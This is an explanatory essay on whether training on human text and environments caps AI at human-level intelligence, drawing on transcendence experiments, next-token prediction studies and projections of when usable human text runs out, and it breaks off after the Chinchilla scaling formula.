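# Whether training environments limit AI to human-level general intelligence, and what simulated and multimodal data can add

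## What the question asks

Developers build most current AI systems through training, in which a program attempts a task and a procedure slightly adjusts its parameters, billions of numbers, to improve the next attempt. What the system can do depends heavily on what it trains on. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, start from text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether a system that starts this way can exceed humans in general capability, not only at one game or trade. If human records do limit what a system can learn, developers will need other training material: simulated worlds, video, scientific measurements, or the results of the system's own actions.

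A training environment, in the broad sense, is everything that supplies a learner's training signal. It may be a fixed dataset or a setting in which the learner acts and sees the results.

### Learning from records and learning from acting

A language model's training begins with pretraining on a very large dataset, mostly human text, divided into tokens that average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this prediction error, but it doesn't check whether the text is true or wise.

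Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and observes the new state. At some point it receives a reward, a number that scores how well things went. Actions that lead to reward become more likely. Because the goal is to maximize total reward over a whole sequence of steps, the agent can learn to take an action that lowers its reward now if it leads to enough reward later.

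The reward comes from a grader, which can be a program that reads off who won a chess game, a second model, or a person. Language models usually go through some RL after pretraining, and Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes a common form of it, in which people give the model's outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Graders are harder to find for office work than for chess. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents in digital workspaces, treats this scarcity as the basic obstacle to learning from such work. It describes an agent that changes the workspace, with no automatic way to tell whether the change served the purpose of the task.

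The two signals also differ in how much information they provide per token. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that an RL episode ending in a single score yields only about one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

Many researchers would use the word "environment" only for RL, but Patel thinks the line between RL and imitation is blurrier. He describes imitation as RL with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward is the accuracy of the guess. Richard Sutton, who co-founded reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it, rejected this sort of comparison in the interview Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he said. He is right that the two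 differ, since an agent's actions determine what it sees next, while a model's guesses don't change its dataset. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same line between data that humans gather and label and data that an agent collects for itself. The two cases still belong together when the question is about ceilings, because in both the learner improves only in the directions that the signal rewards. People also create both the datasets and the RL tasks on which developers train language models, which Patel calls "human furnished playgrounds".

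### Two ways to exceed humans

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Most definitions have two dimensions. The "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), separates depth, or performance on particular tasks, from breadth, or generality across tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines the standard as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems against it from 0% to 100%, using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. This scale is useful for finding gaps in a system's abilities, but it can't measure how far a system exceeds the human standard, and the question here is whether training environments prevent AI from exceeding it.

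Human level here means what skilled individuals can do. Kahn describes superintelligence as AI smarter than any human and potentially smarter than all of humanity, which are two different ways to exceed that level.

Translation software shows the difference between exceeding every individual and exceeding humanity collectively. Nobody speaks a hundred languages well, so a program that handles a hundred outdoes every individual translator. But for each language, some people already have all the knowledge of it that the program has, so the program adds nothing to what humanity knows. To exceed humanity collectively, a system would have to produce something that nobody had, such as a new proof, material or strategy. People arguing about "superhuman" AI often switch between these two senses, and evidence that a system exceeds every individual is much easier to find.

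### Three separate limits

People who doubt that present training can lead past the human level tend to have one of three things in mind.

The source limit is the claim that a learner cannot exceed the people who produced its data. Sutton's description of language models gives the intuition behind it. They learn from a situation and what a person did in it, so a perfect copy would do what the person did. A model that trained only on records of people of known ability and then beat the best of them would be evidence against the claim. The collective version, that a learner cannot exceed those people taken together, needs a harder test. Patel, making the strongest case he can for Sutton's position, supposes that a language model trained on the data of 1900 could not come up with relativity. If such a model did, that would be strong evidence against the collective version. Both tests work only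 if the experimenter keeps other training signals out. Most commercial models therefore can't serve as evidence because, as Sutton complains, outsiders have to guess what those models have already seen.

The supply limit is the claim that useful data or environments will run out before AI passes the human level. It could hold even if the source limit were false, because a method that extracts superhuman skill from human records would not help if it needed ten times the records that exist. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, Sutton says that the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger than anything stored on it, so on his view the shortage is of records, not of things to learn. Steady improvement from a source that grows with computing power instead of human labour would count against the supply limit. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder,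 tests synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or program produces, by asking who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. If production would stop without them, the source still depends on human labour and remains subject to the limit.

A chess program that plays against itself avoids both of these worries, because it needs no human games and can generate new ones indefinitely, but it gets better only at chess. This illustrates the generality limit, the claim that available environments reward narrow skills and do not push a learner towards general intelligence. Evidence against the claim would be transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. Sutton thinks there is very little. He told Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," and credited what generalisation there is to researchers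 who tinker until they find a design that generalises. Patel replied that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems of many kinds. Sutton answered that if a class of problems has only one kind of solution, a system that finds it has not generalised, because there was no other way to get the answers right. This standard is demanding, but it explains why a high score on a familiar type of test is weak evidence of transfer.

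Games with unfamiliar rules are a closer test of generality. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared AI agents with college students, 21 to 30 of them per game, in games whose rules the players had to discover. The best student outscored the agents in two games, GemForge and Grapevine, while an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 outscored the best student in two others. After a weaker round, the human players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents. Current systems can therefore learn unfamiliar games, though they apparently explore less than strong human players. The study did not vary the agents' training environments, so it cannot show whether those environments explain the difference. A direct test of the generality limit would change the training tasks while keeping the model the same, then measure performance on unfamiliar games.

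### Silver and Sutton's argument for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the fullest recent argument that AI needs richer environments. It is a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. David Silver was central to Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and Sutton's argument draws on both the source limit and the supply limit.

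"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the human data that can still improve a strong agent has already been used for training or soon will be. It says progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but gives no measurement. Even unlimited human data would not include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. The paper does not expect a fixed method of generating synthetic data to solve this, because an improving agent would soon outgrow it. The new data has to improve along with the agent, as data from the agent's own interaction with its environment does. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

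When an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the score reflects what the expert believes will happen. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. An agent trained on such scores cannot discover a better strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, because the expert will give it a low score. Kahn illustrates this with a move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which turned out to be a key to the win. If those commentators had scored the move, training would have pushed the program away from it.

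Rewards must therefore come from consequences. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards, meaning signals that arise in the environment itself, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a fitness assistant, or measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. Humans can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but an expert's approval of the recipe after only reading it doesn't count. Nobody wants an assistant that only optimises their heart rate, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's stated goal, then adjusting that choice as the user reports how satisfied they are. They present this as a sketch of one possible approach, but without it grounded rewards would produce many single-purpose optimisers and no general assistant.

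They also apply the argument to reasoning. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one to the other by running experiments and revising their principles to fit the results. They write that an agent without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

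The paper states its conclusion more cautiously at the start than later. It first says that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks, which leaves room for imitation as one ingredient among several. Later it says without qualification that under human-centred training "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". It also conflates two senses of exceeding humans. Most of the reasoning concerns knowledge that nobody has yet, but the closing promise is of capabilities beyond those of "any human", which the translation program already has in its own field. A reader could accept the paper's case about discovery and still think that human records are enough to train an AI that outperforms every individual.

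RL agents had already matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft and much else, all in simulators with a clear reward. But Silver and Sutton concede that these agents did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones, and that breadth came from human data. The environments that best escaped the source limit therefore ran into the generality limit. Silver and Sutton expect agents that act in the real world, over long periods and with many kinds of reward, to combine the breadth of language models with the capacity for discovery that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, showed in chess and Go. In 2025 this was a forecast, based on early agents that could operate a computer and on RL results in mathematics.

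Sutton has since become more critical of simulation. In the Sequoia Capital interview he calls synthetic data "a big mistake" and any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the world itself. This fits poorly with the 2025 paper, which treats a materials simulator as a respectable source of reward. Javed sees value in simulators, provided that agents build and correct their own. Sutton and Silver, who wrote the paper, now both have companies that depend on its thesis. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Javed, and Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which was worth $5 billion by the time Kahn (2026) published *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

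The opposing view is that human records may hold enough to take AI past the human level, or that existing methods can already supply what the records lack. No one has read more than a small fraction of what people have written, and Patel argues that learning to predict all of it has given language models a deep representation of the world. He also thinks human data is the right place to start RL. A model with no knowledge of mathematics would almost never solve an Olympiad problem by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. A pretrained model gets some right, and RL can build on those. AlphaGo first learned from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero, which used none, was better. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language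 models have a lot of potential. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. But he says that whenever researchers began from human knowledge, they became attached to it and lost to methods that scaled better. He admits that his explanation for this pattern is speculation.

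## Whether a model can exceed the people whose records it learns from

A model trained only to predict human text, with no reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards, provides the cleanest test of whether models are limited to the abilities of the people whose records they learn from. The answer also matters for commercial models, because their RL starts from a pretrained predictor.

### What the prediction objective rewards

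A language model's average penalty over a body of text is its cross-entropy, which splits exactly into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Here p stands for the true probabilities of the next token after a given stretch of text, and q for the model's probabilities. The entropy, H(p), measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), is the average of log(p/q) over the text. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the text exactly.

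Suppose that 70% of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and the other 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, which equals the entropy of the people's answers. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.76, even though it puts more weight on the correct answer, because its penalty is large each time somebody writes "Sydney". Training therefore pushes the model's probability for "Canberra" towards the share of people who get the answer right, and away from anything higher.

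The best predictor therefore copies a population of authors rather than any one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyze a group of experts who are all equally likely to answer any given question. The optimal model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, and may not match those of any single expert. If three in ten experts believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and always write "Sydney", and the rest never do, a model of the whole group writes it three times in ten.

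For this idealised case, Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the source limit. If the model answers by drawing at random from its learned probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. The proof depends on every expert being equally likely to answer any given question, and on the model drawing from its probabilities without altering them. A model can exceed its best source when either condition fails, as can happen in practice. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, and developers can make a model choose its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random.

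### Predicting an author and being one

The proof concerns what a perfect predictor would output, but doesn't establish how much ability perfect prediction would take. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He then asks whether this task could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text had. In the comments, he explained that he was answering people who think that training an AI to imitate human text can't make it smarter than the people who wrote the text.

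One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list could start from the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right meets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows, and factoring is far harder than multiplying. A predictor may therefore need more intelligence than the author whose next word it predicts.

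Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a results section after they have seen the results, but a model has to anticipate how the experiment came out. Journalists report events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. An essayist may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting which mistakes a person will make also takes knowledge that the person doesn't need in order to make them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

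Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test this asymmetry experimentally in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They start from an example by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who can name the murderer in a mystery novel just before the reveal must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist, however, may have picked the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards.

One of their experiments uses sequences built from eight symbols. A short program generates each 512-symbol sequence from a table that gives the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The researchers showed a model part of the table and hid the rest. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from transitions that had already occurred in the sequence. It learned to do both, and its final error matched the theoretical value for such a predictor. The generating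 program never estimates anything, so the model had learned a method that its source did not use. This refutes the idea that a predictor can learn only the procedures that produced its data, though it doesn't show a model outthinking people, who can easily count transitions themselves.

The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same records of human chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the final position first. In the first format, a model can work out the position by tracking the moves, but in the second it has to infer how the game reached that position. Although both formats contained the same human knowledge, the models that saw the position first, given enough computing power, predicted less accurately but learned more structure by the researchers' measure.

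The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that training may not produce the abilities that its objective requires. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. One critic in the discussion of his post saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict that well, let alone with a realistic size and amount of data. A defender answered that the post had claimed only that imitating human text does not by itself rule out superhuman ability.

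Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that the harder predictions can take a lot of computation. They took a random row of 32 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple updating rule to it four times. They then hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the final row. The model reached the lowest possible error, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This would be expected if the model in effect tries every possible combination of hidden cells, since there are about a thousand combinations for ten cells and about a billion for thirty.

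A model with limited resources will reduce its error wherever that is easiest, for example by learning grammar, common facts and the habits of particular kinds of writer. When many people share a misconception, the easiest way to predict their next word is often to reproduce the reasoning behind the misconception. Yudkowsky's examples therefore show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but how far a real model gets is an empirical question.

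### People and models at next-word prediction

Models surpassed people at the prediction task itself years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages of ordinary web text and showed them the right answer after every guess. The participants averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, got 56% on the same dataset, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people each spent roughly five hours making more than 500 guesses and still scored between 26% and 32%.

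Some of this gap may arise because tokens can be unfamiliar fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, but they could not tell how much of the change was due to tokenisation and how much to the selected words being easier.

Training also rewards accurate probabilities, not only good first guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed another game. In it, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is in effect choosing among. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This evidence is weaker than the first-guess result because people are bad at stating calibrated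 probabilities, they could choose from only eleven values, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

Predicting text better than people did not make GPT-2 a better writer than they were. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. The predictor also has to track features of the text that don't affect how well it reads.

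The gap has since become a problem for cognitive scientists who use language models to study reading. People read predictable words faster, so a model whose predictions resemble a reader's should help to explain how long the reader spends on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026; preprint 2025) reports that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, however, further gains in prediction made the fit worse, according to the paper, because words were more predictable to the models than to readers.

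Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain much more of their training text than people do of what they read. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never learned the name or have forgotten it. Models retain the current text almost perfectly too. When a passage repeats, they assign its words probabilities close to one, while people predict the repeated words much less accurately.

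The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Models that train on less text fit human reading times better, as do models with restricted access to earlier words, but limiting the training data changes a model in many ways at once. Reading times also reflect ordinary reading, not an expert's best effort to predict. Still, the explanation fits what Shlegeris and colleagues found. A model that predicts "Tupelo" outdoes many readers by using a fact that another person wrote down. Predicting better than people in this way shows that a model can exceed individuals in how much it has read and retained, but it is weak evidence about whether the model reasons better than they do.

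### How chess models beat the players they learned from

A stronger test is whether a model can outperform its sources at what they were trying to do. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its data.

The method depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model turns probabilities into choices. At temperature 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it learned. At lower temperatures it favours the most likely options more strongly, and near zero it picks the most likely option almost every time. The model that learned to give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 is right 70% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always when the temperature is near zero, with no further training.

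When a model chooses the most likely answer, it works like a vote among the people whose records it learned from, and a vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose three judges decide yes-or-no cases independently, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³), and exactly two are right in another 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The majority does better because the judges make their mistakes independently. If they had all learned the same false rule, they would all be wrong on the same cases, and adding more judges who had learned it would not help.

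To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on human chess games from the website Lichess. The full dataset had about a billion games from January to October 2023. For each model, the researchers kept only games by players rated no higher than a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. The researchers gave them no board, rules or player ratings. They calculated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

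At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Both were therefore rated above the best players in their data, the model capped at 1000 by about 450 to 500 points. This happened only at low temperatures, as the averaging proof predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature tested.

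The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of these blunders. The researchers compared the moves that the model capped at 1000 chose at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have drawn at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

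Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The variety of moves that people chose did fall as the rating cap rose, but the researchers measured this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in the sample, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also did not vary diversity while holding skill constant. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may have trouble getting past 1500 whoever it learns from, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

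Voting also discards rare moves, whether good or bad, which is consistent with the failure. If only one player in fifty would find a strong move and thirty would play an ordinary one, the ordinary move wins. A vote can raise weak players to the level of their shared understanding, but it cannot single out ideas better than that, which a self-taught program like AlphaZero can discover.

The chess result also bears on an argument by Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, which a commenter set out in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The argument is that a model can be good at predicting the next word without being able to write long stretches of good text. It trains on text by people, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words. Once it makes a mistake that no human author would make, such as stating that a queen was captured when it was not, it continues as if the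 mistake were true and drifts further from anything it has learned. Another commenter replied that people notice and fix their errors, and that a model could do the same. ChessFormer also had to continue from its own earlier moves, over games that averaged 38 moves for the model capped at 1000, and it still played better than the people whose games it learned from. Compounding errors therefore don't always prevent a model from outperforming its sources, although a chess game is short and Stockfish supplied half of the moves.

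Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the models' answers, so the effect is not limited to chess. But the researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Choosing the right expert and joining what experts know

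Unlike Lichess players, real authors have specialities. They also often share misconceptions, which a simple vote would preserve. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. Skill denoising is the vote described above. In skill selection, the model gives the answer of whichever experts know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question none of them could.

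They tested all three in an invented world, so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. They built a network of facts about fictional people, countries and so on, gave simulated experts different parts of it, and generated sentences from each expert's beliefs. They then trained language models on these sentences and asked the models to complete facts.

In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about a fifth of the facts, but the model got more than 80% right at low temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert. Low temperature favors the experts' most common answer, which can be correct even when most of them are wrong, because their errors are spread over many different answers.

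For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert high accuracy on some of them. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. They also proved, for the case of two experts, that the model can beat both only if each expert's accuracy advantage over the other on a question correlates with how much more often that expert writes about it.

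This condition probably holds for much of law, medicine and engineering, where specialists write a large share of the text. The same mechanism favours errors on subjects where misinformed people write most of the text.

Skill generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows who composed an opera and another knows where that composer was born. Neither can say where the opera's composer was born, but someone who has read both can. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on millions of paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert would know. The model correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple statistical shortcuts.

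The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its errors came mainly from combining them. Rephrasing the single facts raised the score from 34% to 37%, while having the model write out the intermediate answer raised it to more than 60%. In the opera example, the model would first name the composer and then give that person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues observe that writing out the intermediate answer turns the problem back into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

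These percentages come from a small model in an artificial world, so they give little evidence of how well current systems combine facts. They do show that a model can derive conclusions from human records that none of the people who wrote those records had reached. The study does not cover skill discovery, which Abreu and colleagues mention only as something their framework does not capture.

### What human records can and cannot give

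A model can outperform every individual whose records it learns from. One trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1000 played far better than any of them. It is even easier for a model to exceed individuals in breadth, since one model can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, and few people know all three well.

A model could go beyond what people collectively know, because people can record facts without anyone drawing the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose one medical paper reports that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and a paper in another specialty reports that a high level of that protein causes a disease. If nobody has read both papers, a model trained on both could be the first to propose trying the drug against the disease. Silver and Sutton's statement that agents trained on human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge is therefore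 too strong, unless "existing knowledge" includes every consequence of every recorded fact.

Proofs are consequences of this kind too, since a theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down, so human records don't exclude new mathematics in principle. But finding a long chain of reasoning can take as much computation as finding the hidden cells in the experiment by Finzi and colleagues, and the prediction objective doesn't reward a model for finding a proof that appears nowhere in its training text. A model that predicts mathematicians' writing well may have many of the skills needed to search for such a proof, but it needs some other signal that the search has succeeded.

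Errors that all the authors share are a more serious obstacle. If every text blames disease on bad air, a vote among the authors will give the same wrong answer, and there is no better-informed specialist to select. A model might notice that some recorded cases fit the theory badly, but only if people recorded those cases in enough detail. A model cannot learn from these records any facts that nobody has observed and that don't follow from what people have observed. It can propose the new use for the drug from the two papers, but someone still has to run a trial to find out whether the drug works for that use.

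## How much human text remains and how far it can be stretched

Developers have improved language models for years by training larger ones on more text. Whether the supply of text limits this approach depends on how much usable text is left and how far developers can stretch it.

### Counting the text

The best-known estimate of the supply of human text is in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They revised the paper in 2024.

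The revised estimate starts with the size of Google's index, which the researchers put at about 250 billion web pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers' median is 510 trillion, from a simulation that draws each quantity from its range of uncertainty.

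Much of this text doesn't help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance, based on other researchers' experiments training models on filtered web text. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because training on the same text more than once can still help a model. The paper's estimate is about 400 trillion tokens, which is what you get, for example, by keeping a fifth of the text and counting it four times. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

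The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so repeating the text can't stretch it further. The amount of distinct, usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

The estimate has also changed a lot since 2022, when it put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that models would use all of it by 2024. That version was based on the assumption that roughly half of any good dataset had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that models could be trained effectively on repeated text, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

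### When the text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when human text would run short by comparing the stock with demand. The largest training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year and held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The first projection of demand extended that trend, which assumes that computing power keeps up, so they added a second based on the computing power developers were likely to have.

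Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6), so a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would call for about 400 trillion tokens, which is the whole stock. Combining the two projections, Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run to need that much text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

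Developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text costs less each time somebody uses it, so a company with many users may save money by "overtraining". Under the formula, multiplying the tokens per parameter by k multiplies the text needed for a given amount of computation by √k. Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes 2.2 times as much text and moves the date to 2027. A factor of 100 takes ten times as much and moves it to 2025. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by a factor of about 10.

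Some of those dates have now arrived, so they can be compared with practice. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) lists the dataset sizes disclosed by developers of downloadable models. DeepSeek (2026) and Microsoft AI (2026) have since published figures for DeepSeek-V4 and MAI-Thinking-1.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | Tramel |
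| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 trillion | Tramel |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion | Tramel |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2026 | about 30.5 trillion, partly images | Tramel |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Tramel |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | DeepSeek |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | Microsoft AI |

The largest disclosed dataset is still one from April 2025, and the figures for 2026 cluster around 30 trillion tokens. If datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. No disclosed run has come near the full stock. The plateau may mean that good text is getting harder to find, or that developers now gain more from better text and from RL than from extra text. The disclosed figures aren't enough to tell which, particularly since OpenAI, Google and others keep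 the dataset sizes of their flagship models secret.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the best evidence that human text has not run out at the current scale. Microsoft AI chose not to pretrain it on model-written text, tried to remove any that had got into its sources, and still assembled 30 trillion tokens.

Microsoft's report also allows a rough check on the stock. According to a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), 24.2 billion pages of Common Crawl were left after filtering and the removal of duplicates. At 7,000 bytes a page and 4 bytes a token, those pages would contain about 42 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put all of Common Crawl at 130 trillion, and 10% to 40% of that is 13 to 52 trillion, so the 42 trillion figure falls within their range. The check is loose because the pages that survive filtering may be longer than average, and Microsoft may have dropped some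 that its own web collection already held.

The web is also growing. *Will we run out of data?* assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, or 12% to 20% a year, although some of these may be new copies of old pages. Faster growth would not change the forecast much. After a decade of growth at 20% a year, the stock would be about 2.4 times as large as at 10%, which covers one more year of growth in demand at the old rate.

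Many of the new pages are not human text. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi, 2025) cites a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of newly published pages, and another estimate that 30% to 40% of the active web is synthetic. These figures depend on methods for guessing who wrote a text, and the first includes pages that a model only partly wrote. Even so, DeepSeek filters batches of automatically generated and templated pages out of its training data, and Microsoft AI removes whole sites with extensive AI-generated content.

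Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but adding all of this private text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. They also think that the stock of images and video is too small to prevent the shortage. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

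### What more text would buy

The value of the remaining text depends on how much it would improve a model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built.

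L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token on text the model hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, an estimate of the text's entropy. A and a describe how fast the loss falls as the model grows, and B and b describe how fast it falls with more text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

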